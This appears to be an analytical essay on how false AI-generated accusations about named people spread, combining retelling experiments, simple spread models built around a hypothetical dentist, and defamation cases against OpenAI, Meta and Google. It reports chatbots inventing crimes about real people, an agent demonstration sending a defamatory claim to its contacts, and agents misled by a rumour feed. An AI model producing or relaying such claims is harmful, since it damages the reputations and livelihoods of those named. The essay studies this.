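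Experimenters can build a result into their instructions by accident. To check for this, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment with three sets of instructions, one of which removed every demand about accuracy. Experiments on how models retell accusations would need a similar control, because a model told to "pass on this rumour" may imitate the style of a rumour.

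### What readers make of the final version

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each type of text. Some read the original, and others read the version produced after 100 steps and a final rewriting for humans. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could name the councilman who had opposed the project, because his name had nearly always dropped out. Readers in this group noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less informative.

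People preferred the relayed versions of the sweetener texts. The hedged text's average credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7, and willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. The assertive text's credibility also rose, from 3.42 to 4.31. For the two emotional posts, people preferred the originals, and the more intense post's rating for how genuine it seemed fell from 6.02 to 4.74 after relaying.

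A claim about Quillby is more like the sweetener text than the emotional post, since a patient reads it for information. If the result carries over, her patients would find a cautious rumour more believable, and be more willing to repeat it, after it had passed through several AI systems. However, the original texts in this experiment were unusual, one full of hedges and the other full of boasts, and a competent human editor might have improved both just as much. Higher credibility also didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners, so it may not change what patients do.

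### Do accusations grow harsher between machines?

These experiments mostly count against the idea that gossip between AI systems runs "feral", with claims becoming more extreme as they pass from one system to the next. When models retold texts, insults disappeared, disgust turned into hope, and very assertive language became more moderate. Looser instructions, which give a model the most room to embellish, made texts more positive. Gemini mostly deleted details rather than adding them when it relayed the news.

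The experiments support the prediction better on certainty, at least for claims that start out hedged. But none of them measured whether the alleged offence became more serious, for example whether poor record-keeping turned into an injured patient. The closest evidence is that in 2023 ChatGPT interpreted ambiguous events negatively. That test is worth repeating with current models, because a summary might turn an ambiguous phrase like "stopped practising for a few months" into something worse.

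The accusation is more likely to keep its substance and lose the doubts attached to it. This could be worse for Quillby than wild gossip, because a wild story might make listeners suspicious, whereas a short, calm sentence would not. However, the experimenters mostly asked their models to summarise, relay or rephrase. A chatbot tuned to entertain, or an automated account set up to attract clicks, might well behave differently.

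### Chains that mix people and models

A claim would probably pass through both people and machines on its way from a chatbot to a town wiki. The closest experiment is about creative writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) passed stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and others had a person in just one role. Across 427 stories, people more often cut or transformed what they received, while models tended to keep it and elaborate on it. When a person did the planning, the variety this created between stories lasted through the later AI stages.

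If the same thing happened with accusations, it would be bad for Quillby, because whatever the first teller put in would stay and grow. But Li and colleagues asked everyone to make the story as creative as possible, which is very different from relaying news. Gemini, when asked only for the important parts, cut most of the text.

No experiment seems to have tracked an accusation as people and models took turns retelling it. In a demonstration in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent followed an instruction to send its contacts a defamatory claim about a named person, but the paper did not measure how the wording changed between retellings. A mixed chain could do more harm than a chain of only people or only models, because people and models may drop different details. For example, a neighbour might repeat a chatbot's claim without mentioning the chatbot, but keep the word "apparently". If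 she then asked an AI tool to tidy up her account for the town's website, the tool might remove "apparently", and it could not restore the source because she had never mentioned it.

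## A model of one false claim, with numbers

Some simple arithmetic can show which steps in the spread of the claim about Maren Quillby would matter most. It needs four quantities:

- c, the chance that the core accusation ("Quillby lost her licence") survives one retelling
- h, the chance that the hedge survives the same retelling, if the core does
- R, the average number of new tellers that each teller creates by word of mouth
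- r, the average number of further tellers that each teller creates through written copies

The values below are illustrative, except where a named study supplies them.

### Losing the hedge before the accusation

Suppose each retelling keeps the core of the claim with probability c = 0.8 and, when it does, keeps the hedge with probability h = 0.3. After n retellings, the core survives with probability cⁿ, and a surviving copy still has its hedge with probability hⁿ. After three retellings, the core survives in 51% of chains (0.8³), and the hedge is gone in 97% of those (1 − 0.3³).

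The second figure doesn't depend much on the exact value of h. In *Lost Before Translation*, hedges had a half-life of one step when Gemini retold a news story, which suggests an h of about 0.5. Even with that value, 88% of surviving copies would have no hedge after three retellings.

The 51% is less certain, because c probably isn't constant. In the same chains, about a third of the details were left after 20 steps and about a third after 100. A constant c that fitted the first 20 steps would have left less than 1% after 100. Probably some details are easily lost and others last much longer, so those that survive the early steps tend to keep surviving. The same could be true of accusations. If half of them had a c of 0.6 and half a c of 1, the average would still be 0.8, but 50% would survive ten retellings instead of 11%.

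People's retellings are harder to summarise. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had crowd workers shorten the abstracts of 16 medical papers in five stages, from about 2,000 characters to 64. Each worker saw only the previous summary. Key words became more likely to survive each further step, while whole facts became less likely to. Some of that decline must come from the length limit, which halved at each stage. But when other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to the same lengths, their summaries gave the paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points more often. So the words "dentist" and "licence" might survive while the connection between them changes.

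In this model, a claim either survives retelling or vanishes, but retelling can also change what a claim says. One chain of retellings about coffee and mortality ended by contradicting the paper it came from. A fuller model would include this third outcome, which would cover, for example, a story in which the witness against a colleague becomes the offender.

Exact copying is the opposite case. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) studied posts that people copied and pasted on Facebook and measured their mutation rate, the fraction of copies that introduce new edits. Share buttons have since replaced much of this copying and pasting, as *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out. For someone who presses a share button, c and h are both 1.

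### How many people tell it

Suppose each teller mentions the story to six people, and each of them has a 10% chance of repeating it. R is then 0.6. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) treats the early spread of fake news in the same way, as a branching process in which the number of contacts times the chance of passing the story on gives the average number of new spreaders. The first teller creates 0.6 new tellers on average, those create 0.36 more, and so on:

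expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.6, a story has an average of 2.5 tellers, including the first. If the number of new tellers per teller varies randomly around R (a Poisson distribution), 55% of stories stop with the first teller. R counts only people who repeat the accusation itself, so it already accounts for retellings that leave it out.

The hedge survives rather better here than in the three-step chain. If the first teller says "apparently", the rumour has 2.5 tellers on average, and about 1.2 of them say it. This is because most of the telling in a short-lived rumour happens near its start, before the hedge has had many chances to disappear.

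Now suppose that one teller in 20 puts the story on a web page, and that each page eventually produces ten new tellers. Written copies then add r = 0.5 tellers per teller, so R + r is 1.1. Because this total is above 1, each generation of tellers is larger on average than the one before, and the claim can persist indefinitely.

The claim can still die out, and usually does. If each teller produces an average of 1.1 new tellers, with purely random variation, about 82% of such claims would disappear. If 0.5 of that average comes from rare pages that produce ten tellers each, as assumed here, the figure is about 96%, because most claims die out before anyone writes a page.

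A neighbour who keeps the claim to herself prevents 2.5 tellings on average, counting her own and those that would have followed by word of mouth. A volunteer who decides not to write the wiki entry prevents about 25, because the entry would have led ten more people to repeat the claim, and others to repeat it after them. Stopping one page would therefore help Quillby ten times as much as silencing one neighbour, provided she stopped it before anyone read it.

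The page also interrupts the decay. If the volunteer hears the story third-hand, it has very probably lost its hedge, and the page preserves that version. A reader who repeats it starts from a complete accusation and has an 80% chance of passing on the core. If the story had reached the same person by word of mouth alone, the core would have had a 41% chance of surviving all four retellings.

Near the threshold, small changes in r have a large effect on the expected number of tellers. With R at 0.6, the expected total is five tellers when r is 0.2, ten when it is 0.3 and 20 when it is 0.35. Halving r from 0.5 to 0.25 would turn a claim that could last indefinitely into one with fewer than seven tellers on average. Taking down a page early could therefore prevent many retellings, even if some readers had already seen it. If other pages had already copied the claim, r would fall by much less.

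### People who stop telling

A branching process assumes an endless supply of people who haven't heard the story, but a small town soon runs short of them. Daryl Daley and David Kendall published the classic model of a rumour in a limited population in 1965. According to *Epidemic Modelling*, a possible similarity between the spread of ideas and of infections prompted their work. They divided the population into ignorants, who haven't heard the rumour, spreaders, who are telling it, and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader too. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour finds it stale and becomes a stifler, so when two spreaders meet, both stop. In a later version by Maki and Thompson, only the spreader who started the conversation stops.

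Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, prove how large such a rumour gets at its peak. For a large population, their equations for the Maki–Thompson version reduce to

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

where x is the share of people who haven't heard the rumour and y is the share now spreading it. The spreaders peak at 31%, when half the population has heard. They reach zero when x is 0.203, so about a fifth of the population never hears the rumour at all.

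Lebensztayn and Rodriguez also note that these models, unlike epidemic models, have no threshold. This is consistent with the result that a rumour with R below 1 must die out, because the models differ in why people stop spreading it. Daley and Kendall's spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumour. Hardly anyone knows it at the beginning, so the first teller keeps recruiting. If spreaders in the Maki–Thompson version pass the rumour on in only some of their conversations, it grows more slowly but reaches the same peak.

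Real people also stop telling a story because they forget it, get bored or check the licensing board's register. If they do so often enough, each creates fewer than one new teller on average and the threshold returns. Setting R = 0.6 assumes that this happens in Quillby's town. If people there behaved like Daley and Kendall's spreaders instead, most of them would hear the story without anybody writing it down. A stifler still knows the story, so he can add it to a wiki when someone asks for local information.

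### Hearing it from several people

The survival calculation gave each listener one teller. Altay and colleagues relaxed the same assumption when they modelled what happens to a rumour's credible source, such as a friend's father in the police, over many retellings. They used evolutionary causal matrices, which are tables of what people pass on given what they received. The experiments supply the entries. In a simplified version with only two kinds of attribution, the table looks like this:

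| Attribution received | Passes on a credible source | Passes on no credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Credible source | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| No credible source | 3.1% | 96.9% |

Applying the table to one generation's attributions gives the next generation's, and the step can be repeated. If every copy starts with a credible source, 64% have one after the first retelling, 41% after the second and 28% after the third. The share eventually settles near 8%, where people invent credible sources as often as they drop them. Altay and colleagues' full table also includes the number of links, and with it about 80% of rumours end up attributed to somebody one step away with no special knowledge.

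Such a table assumes that people respond only to the version they have just heard and that every generation of retellers behaves like the people in the experiment. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't repeat the rumour, so it can show which attribution becomes most common among the surviving copies, but not how many copies there are.

Altay and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people, each of whom heard the rumour from between one and four members of the previous generation. In their experiments, someone who received the attribution to a knowledgeable friend of a friend passed it on with probability 0.45. If x is the share of people using that attribution and each listener hears from k tellers, the share in the next generation is on average

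1 − (1 − 0.45x)ᵏ

When x is small, this is roughly 0.45k times x, so the attribution can spread only if 0.45k is greater than 1. Two tellers give 0.9, which is not quite enough. Three give 1.35, and the formula then settles at about 64% of the population. This is why a story in a close-knit town might keep a detail like "her friend works at the licensing board".

The same rule changes the first result for Quillby. With c at 0.8 and two tellers per listener, the accusation settles at about 94% of copies instead of fading away. The hedge still disappears, because a hedged copy produces another hedged copy with probability 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and hedges would need five tellers per listener to last.

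Even five tellers may be too few, because the rule assumes that hearing a detail once can outweigh hearing any number of versions without it. That is plausible for a detail that improves the story, such as a policeman. It is less plausible for a word like "apparently", because a neighbour who hears it from one friend and a flat statement from four others has little reason to choose the cautious wording.

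### Three reports or one

Hearing a story several times also affects whether a patient should believe it. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a dentist has lost her licence, or a 1% chance. Suppose also that a report is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 5:

odds after k reports = (1/99) × 5ᵏ

One report gives odds of 5 to 99, or about 5%. Three independent reports give 125 to 99, or about 56%. But if all three came from the same man, they count as one report, and her estimate should stay at about 5%. If source shortening keeps her from knowing this, her estimate will be about 50 percentage points too high.

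The starting odds matter too. If one dentist in 1,000 loses a licence, three independent reports raise the probability to only 11%. A cautious patient may go elsewhere even at 5%.

Reports can also be partly dependent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families of models, which had to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

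effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. It was 0.391 on the main test, so nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

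As a rough guide, we can replace k in the patient's calculation with the number of effective votes. Three reports with this correlation count as 1.68 effective votes and bring her estimate to about 13%. Nine bring it to about 25%, and no number of them would bring it past about 38%. Nine independent reports would have made her practically certain. Bayes's rule doesn't strictly justify this shortcut, and errors about sentences may be more or less correlated than errors about dentists.

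### Asking a second chatbot

A careful patient might check the story by asking two chatbots from different companies. Suppose both learned from the same town wiki that Quillby lost her licence, and both repeat it. After the first answer, the second would be the same whether or not the claim was true. It shows the patient that the wiki page is influential, but it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1, so the probability stays at 5%.

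Chatbots can make the same error even when they have no obvious source page in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better chatbots may not be more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 of them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

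Multiple-choice questions make it easier for chatbots to agree on a wrong answer, because there are only a few wrong answers and one is often tempting. Two chatbots inventing claims about Quillby would have far more possibilities. If both said she lost her licence in 2019, the claim probably came from a shared source. That source might be a web page, true or false, or the patient, if she asked both chatbots "Why did Quillby lose her licence in 2019?"

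Asking one chatbot repeatedly is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority answer from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed.

AI systems that consult one another can make the patient's mistake too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of AI agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or sent the question to a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion, so that a later agent can tell repetition from independent support. That would help with Quillby's story only if the record went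 back to the chatbot.

Belief also affects how far the story spreads. Altay and colleagues' participants were more willing to share rumours that were plausible, had a credible source and had passed through few people. A patient who mistakes three copies for three reports is therefore probably more willing to pass the story on, and R rises as the story circulates. The spread calculation kept R fixed, so it may underestimate the spread of rumours that people hear often.

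### Measuring c, h, R and r

Researchers could estimate c and h by having chains of people retell a story about an invented dentist and checking at each step whether the accusation and the hedge were still there. They would need to test many different accusations, since an average could hide a few that survive retelling very well. For written copies, they could compare successive versions of the same text, as *Information Evolution in Social Networks* did with Facebook posts.

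The nearest figure so far for R is the 18% of stories that Acerbi's participants said they would share with friends. If people acted on that and each teller told three friends, R would be 0.54, but stated intentions are a weak basis for such an important number. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* describes an epidemiological method for estimating R from the sizes of outbreaks that died out. For rumours, an average size of 2.5 tellers would imply an R of 0.6, and the spread of sizes would show whether a few tellers did most of the spreading.

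Researchers seldom notice a rumour that only two people have told. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) found a value of about 1.8 in 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, but that sample included only cascades that had grown. An unbiased estimate would have to start from a list of false claims compiled before anyone knew which would spread, such as a random sample of chatbot errors.

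To estimate r, researchers would need to know how often tellers write a claim down, how many people read each page, and how many of those readers repeat it. Edit histories and visitor logs could provide much of the data for the first two. The third is harder to measure, because a reader who mentions Quillby to a friend leaves no trace on the wiki, and a chatbot that repeats the page to a hundred users may appear in the logs as a single visit.

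## Documented cases of named people

Lawsuits record the spread of a false statement better than gossip does, because anyone who sues for defamation normally has to show that somebody else received the statement. Lawyers call this publication, even when only one person read it. Court papers, complaints to regulators and news reports are therefore the main evidence of how AI-generated claims about real people have spread. They need careful reading, since a complaint gives one side's account, and a judge deciding whether a case may go ahead usually has to assume that the account is true.

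### Claims that stopped with one reader

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT instead described a case accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the real lawsuit. According to *Walters v. OpenAI*, Riehl recognised the error, checked the actual complaint and did not publish the claim.

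ChatGPT had distorted a real source, and Riehl was unusually well placed to notice because he had asked about that source. Walters sued anyway and lost in May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he lost because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes produces inaccurate information and because Riehl admitted that he had not believed the answer. The ruling concerned what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have concluded, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The court did not hold that such a claim could never mislead anybody.

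ChatGPT generated a false claim that Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had committed sexual misconduct on a student trip to Alaska, and cited a non-existent *Washington Post* article. Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had asked it for examples of harassment at American law schools. Volokh told Turley, who described the experience in *USA Today*. *The Washington Post* then found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, was repeating the accusation and citing Turley's article. The original answer had reached one sceptical reader, but Turley had to repeat the accusation to deny it, and this gave Bing a source.

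Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen is the only known reader of that answer, which also correctly gave the number and sexes of his children and his home town. Anyone who knew him slightly would have recognised those details and might have taken them as evidence for the rest.

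The privacy organisation noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It relied on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, which applies whether or not anyone else has read the falsehood. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb said the false information might still be in the model.

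### Claims that reached more people

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, then mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower in the bribery scandal, not an offender. Because he was mayor, constituents had reasons to look him up and could easily tell him what they found. A private person might never have learnt of the false claim, even if just as many people had read it.

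Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the case. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write his name or Turley's. The block prevents a false accusation, but it also prevents the true account, in which Hood behaved well, and any answer about someone else called Brian Hood.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two companies. The first suit, filed against Meta in April 2025, concerned its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. By his account, he found out when a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot of the answer. Documented retellings like this are rare, and this one seems quite different from those in laboratory studies. The screenshot copied the accusation word for word and showed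 that it came from an AI system, so neither the details nor the source were lost. The dealership also had a quarrel with Starbuck, a motive that experimenters seldom give their participants. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he then advised the company on AI bias.

He sued Google two months later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the two cases appear to involve different models and largely different falsehoods. But Starbuck alleges that on four separate days in August 2025, Google's AI, like Meta's, placed him at the Capitol. News outlets had been reporting on the Meta case for months by then. Nobody has established whether Google's system drew the accusation from stories reporting that it was false, as Bing had with Turley, or whether the two models separately generated the same falsehood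 about a conservative activist.

Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims about sexual assault, a shooting and the mistreatment of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck also alleges that the system invented sources. Some of the statements look like the escalation that Krueger and Osler expect from unchecked gossip. According to the list, the system generated a claim on 16 August that he "had been accused" of stalking, which had led to a restraining order. On 19 August it generated claims that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order and was a risk to children because of his "confirmed criminal record".

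That reading is probably too simple. The answers from the first day already included an accusation of raping a minor. Starbuck chose which answers to put in his complaint, and the ruling does not include the questions that prompted them. Several answers from one day could also come from a single conversation, in which a model builds on what it has already written.

The evidence about how many people saw the false statements is much weaker than the alleged figure suggests. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 people, a figure that came from the chatbot. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the chatbot of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on it for this figure. The objection is a good one, especially as chatbots don't normally have access to counts of their own users. Adams still let the figure stand because a Delaware plaintiff at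 this stage needs only an allegation that could possibly be true.

Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements, and that two people approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other said they believed he had joined the Capitol riot. The ruling mentions no one else who said they believed the statements. Starbuck has not named either person, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them might become a problem. Starbuck says that he fears an attack on his family and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. He was already controversial, and the ruling does not tie any particular threat to a chatbot's answer.

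Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, about Bard, the chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent two letters to Google in the summer of 2025, the second on 12 August, two days before the first of the 22 statements. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman's reply that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023". Both accounts could be partly right if Google stopped the answers he first complained about but newer models produced different ones.

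Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026, so the parties can now demand evidence from each other. That evidence may include server logs showing how many people received which answers. No case so far has made such logs public.

False claims about James Keene, who is suing Google in federal court in Illinois, have recurred over a longer period. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations. In May 2025 Google told users that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Wikipedia contained no such claim. The series is about Keene getting close to a suspected serial killer in prison. That man is serving a life sentence, and Google probably conflated the two.

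Keene complained within days and alleges that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. In June 2026, more than a year later, an AI Overview (the machine-written summary above Google's search results) again described him as serving a life sentence, this time naming a prison town. A July result called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene names several people who he says saw these or similar results. If he is right, Google had no single text to correct, because each search could produce a new answer from the same confusing material. The error could disappear and later return in different words.

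### Claims that people acted on

In two cases, an AI answer is more clearly linked to a loss. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after the organisers read a Google AI Overview that described him as a sex offender. The overview had attributed to him the convictions of another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to MacIsaac, and Google changed the answer.

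Although Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is a company rather than a person, its case has unusually good evidence of lost business. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that its sales staff had noticed more customers than usual cancelling their contracts. When asked why, customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but never Wolf River. Google said that most AI Overviews are accurate and that it had acted quickly once it learnt of the problem. The company is suing for its losses, and a court has yet to decide how much of the fall in sales the overview caused.

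Both claims attributed real offences to the wrong party, which may help explain why people acted on them. Because the offences were real and had real sources, the answers contained names and details that a suspicious reader could have confirmed. A concert organiser who looked up the convictions would have found that they existed. People who read the claims about MacIsaac and Wolf River also had a decision to make, and they could protect themselves by cancelling at little loss to themselves, like the patient who goes to another dentist just in case.

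The organisers and the customers could read the accusation directly from Google when they were deciding whether to do business with its subject, so neither case depended on a long chain of retelling. Some of them presumably told colleagues or spouses, but the damage would have followed even if they had told nobody. A false claim can therefore seriously harm someone even when R (the average number of new tellers per teller) is close to zero, if the few people who read it are those whose decisions affect that person.

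### Two German cases

German courts dealt with two more cases of conflation in 2026. In the first, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publishing house, and the AI Overview for that search began "Yes". It then described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes. The publisher said these were the practices of unrelated firms. The overview cited a law firm's warning about one of those firms, but the warning did not mention the publisher.

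On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the statements. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's content, and that review sites carried complaints about the publisher, including some from customers who had paid for subscriptions they never received. The judges answered that the overview contained connections found in none of the linked pages. The publisher also had nobody else to sue, because the owners of those pages had never made the accusation.

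Google's handling of the complaint shows how slowly a correction can arrive. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews corrected the error by warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but anyone who repeats the warning without the "not" will connect the two names again.

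The other case concerned a doctor who had left a post as professor and senior consultant at a university hospital at the end of June 2026. According to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), searching for his name with the German word for a suspension from duties produced a detailed answer from Google's AI Mode, which writes full replies to searches. The answer attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes. A colleague told him on 28 August. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September also failed, and similar text appeared for other search terms. The regional court in Aachen then banned the statements in urgent proceedings.

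Adding "suspension" to a search for a doctor's name makes sense only if the searcher already suspects something, and a consultant's recent departure is the sort of ambiguous event that people in retelling experiments turned into bad news. Someone with a vague suspicion could have typed in the term and come away convinced. But neither the doctor's nor the publisher's case identifies a patient or customer who went elsewhere. An injunction to stop a false statement does not require proof of such a loss, so these records are better evidence that the answers existed than that they spread.

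### Warning labels and responsibility

Companies argue that users know AI answers can be wrong. In Keene's case, according to Bot Mutiny, Google described AI Overviews as starting points for research and pointed to a notice that they "may include mistakes". This argument succeeded for OpenAI in Georgia but has not yet succeeded for Google. The judge in Keene's case found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared at all. In Starbuck's case, Adams declined to consider the notices without evidence of what users had seen. The Munich Regional Court I went furthest, holding that a statement's author is not excused merely because readers could disprove it by following the links. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside, and added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every sentence.

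Labels had small effects in most experiments, which fits the sceptical judges' view better. A line of small print is unlikely to make ordinary readers treat an accusation as meaningless. Riehl's main protection was that he had the real lawsuit to hand. But OpenAI also has a fair point that a company that warns its users, and doesn't know it is about to produce a falsehood about Walters, has behaved differently from a newspaper that carelessly prints one.

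In American law, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI stressed in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that Walters was nationally known. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the answer in advance. Starbuck and Keene both rely on their earlier complaints to show that Google did know. An unsuccessful complaint can therefore still strengthen a later lawsuit, though Google can reply that knowing about a past error doesn't mean it knew what a model would write later.

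Courts also differ on whether the reader must have believed the claim. Walters lost partly because Riehl didn't believe it. Adams explains that in Delaware a plaintiff need only show that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, so a ruling for the plaintiff there would not prove that anyone believed it.

It is less clear who is liable for a claim that an AI system only passes on. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one from Berlin four days later, about AI texts that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The Berlin judges did not treat those texts as Google's own commercial communication, partly because each statement matched a linked search result. That was a trademark case, and a court might well decide differently about someone's reputation. If the same distinction applies there, Quillby would have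 a better case against a search company whose AI invented her lost licence than against one whose AI accurately summarised the town wiki. In the second case, she might have to sue the volunteer who wrote the line. The volunteer and the gossiping neighbour would have little defence if they argued that a chatbot said it first, since the law in most English-speaking countries treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement much like its originator.

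The Munich court was deciding on a preliminary injunction, so its ruling may not be final. In a statement to The Decoder, reported in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and that they are designed to reflect what is already on the web. Even if that is true, a tiny error rate across billions of searches could still produce many cases like MacIsaac's.

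### How far each claim travelled

For each original claim, the table lists the reader on record who was furthest removed from it, excluding people who learnt of it from later news coverage. "Alleged" marks points based on the word of the person or company suing.

| Subject and system | False claim | Most distant known reader | Known consequence | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
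| Holmen, ChatGPT | Killed two of his sons | Holmen himself | Distress | ChatGPT had stopped making it by the time noyb complained |
| Walters, ChatGPT | Embezzled from a gun-rights group | One journalist, who did not believe it | None beyond the lawsuit | No return on record |
| Turley, ChatGPT | Harassed a student | One professor, who told him | None known | Bing repeated it from Turley's own article |
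| Doctor in the Aachen case, Google | Had a criminal conviction | A colleague, who told him | None shown | Google declined to act, then a court banned the claim |
| Publisher in the Munich case, Google | Ran subscription scams | No customer identified | None shown | Similar text, then a warning against the mix-up |
| Hood, ChatGPT | Went to prison for bribery | Members of the public | None known | ChatGPT later broke off at his name |
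| Starbuck, Meta | Joined the Capitol riot | Followers of a dealership that posted it (alleged) | Legal settlement | Google's AI made the same claim (alleged) |
| Starbuck, Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | Two people who approached him (alleged) | Fear and distress (alleged) | New claims after each complaint (alleged) |
| Keene, Google | Serving life for murder | Several named people (alleged) | None shown | New versions until September 2026 (alleged) |
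| Wolf River, Google | Faced legal action by the state | Customers | Cancelled contracts (alleged) | Google reported a fix |
| MacIsaac, Google | Was a sex offender | Concert organisers | A cancelled concert | Google changed the answer, and the organisers apologised |

The two claims at the bottom reached people who had business with the subject. The number of readers seems to matter less, since MacIsaac lost a concert because a handful of organisers saw the claim about him, while Hood apparently lost nothing when members of the public read about him. The type of product may also matter, though two cases are far too few to settle that. All the claims known to have lost their subjects business came from search summaries, which people see without choosing to consult a chatbot.

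These accusations entered the record as news about AI mistakes. None is known to have entered an encyclopedia or a news story as fact.

### Which cases come to light

A case becomes known only if its subject hears of the false claim and can contest it. Walters had a radio programme, Turley had a newspaper column and Starbuck had a large online following. The doctor in Aachen depended on a colleague, and Wolf River depended on sales staff who thought to ask departing customers why they were leaving. People who hire someone else or book another dentist because of a false claim seldom tell its subject.

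A made-up example shows how badly this can skew the known cases. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 false accusations, of which 900 go no further than one reader and 100 harm the subject. Suppose also that subjects learn of 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, because people are more likely to notice a harm such as a cancelled concert. The public will then hear of nine harmless cases and ten harmful ones. Harmful claims would make up 53% of the known cases but only 10% of all of them, and 90 of the 100 people harmed would never find out why. Case records can therefore exaggerate how often a false claim does damage while leaving out most of the damage. The real percentages can't be worked out from lawsuits, however many are collected.

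The people in the known cases are also unrepresentative. Most were already in public life, so there was text about them for a model to garble, and journalists wanted to hear from them. A plaintiff who suspects that a chatbot makes false statements about him will also question it repeatedly, and may generate many that no one else would ever have seen. Although this is a sensible way to gather evidence of a faulty product, it is a poor way to estimate how often strangers encounter the fault.

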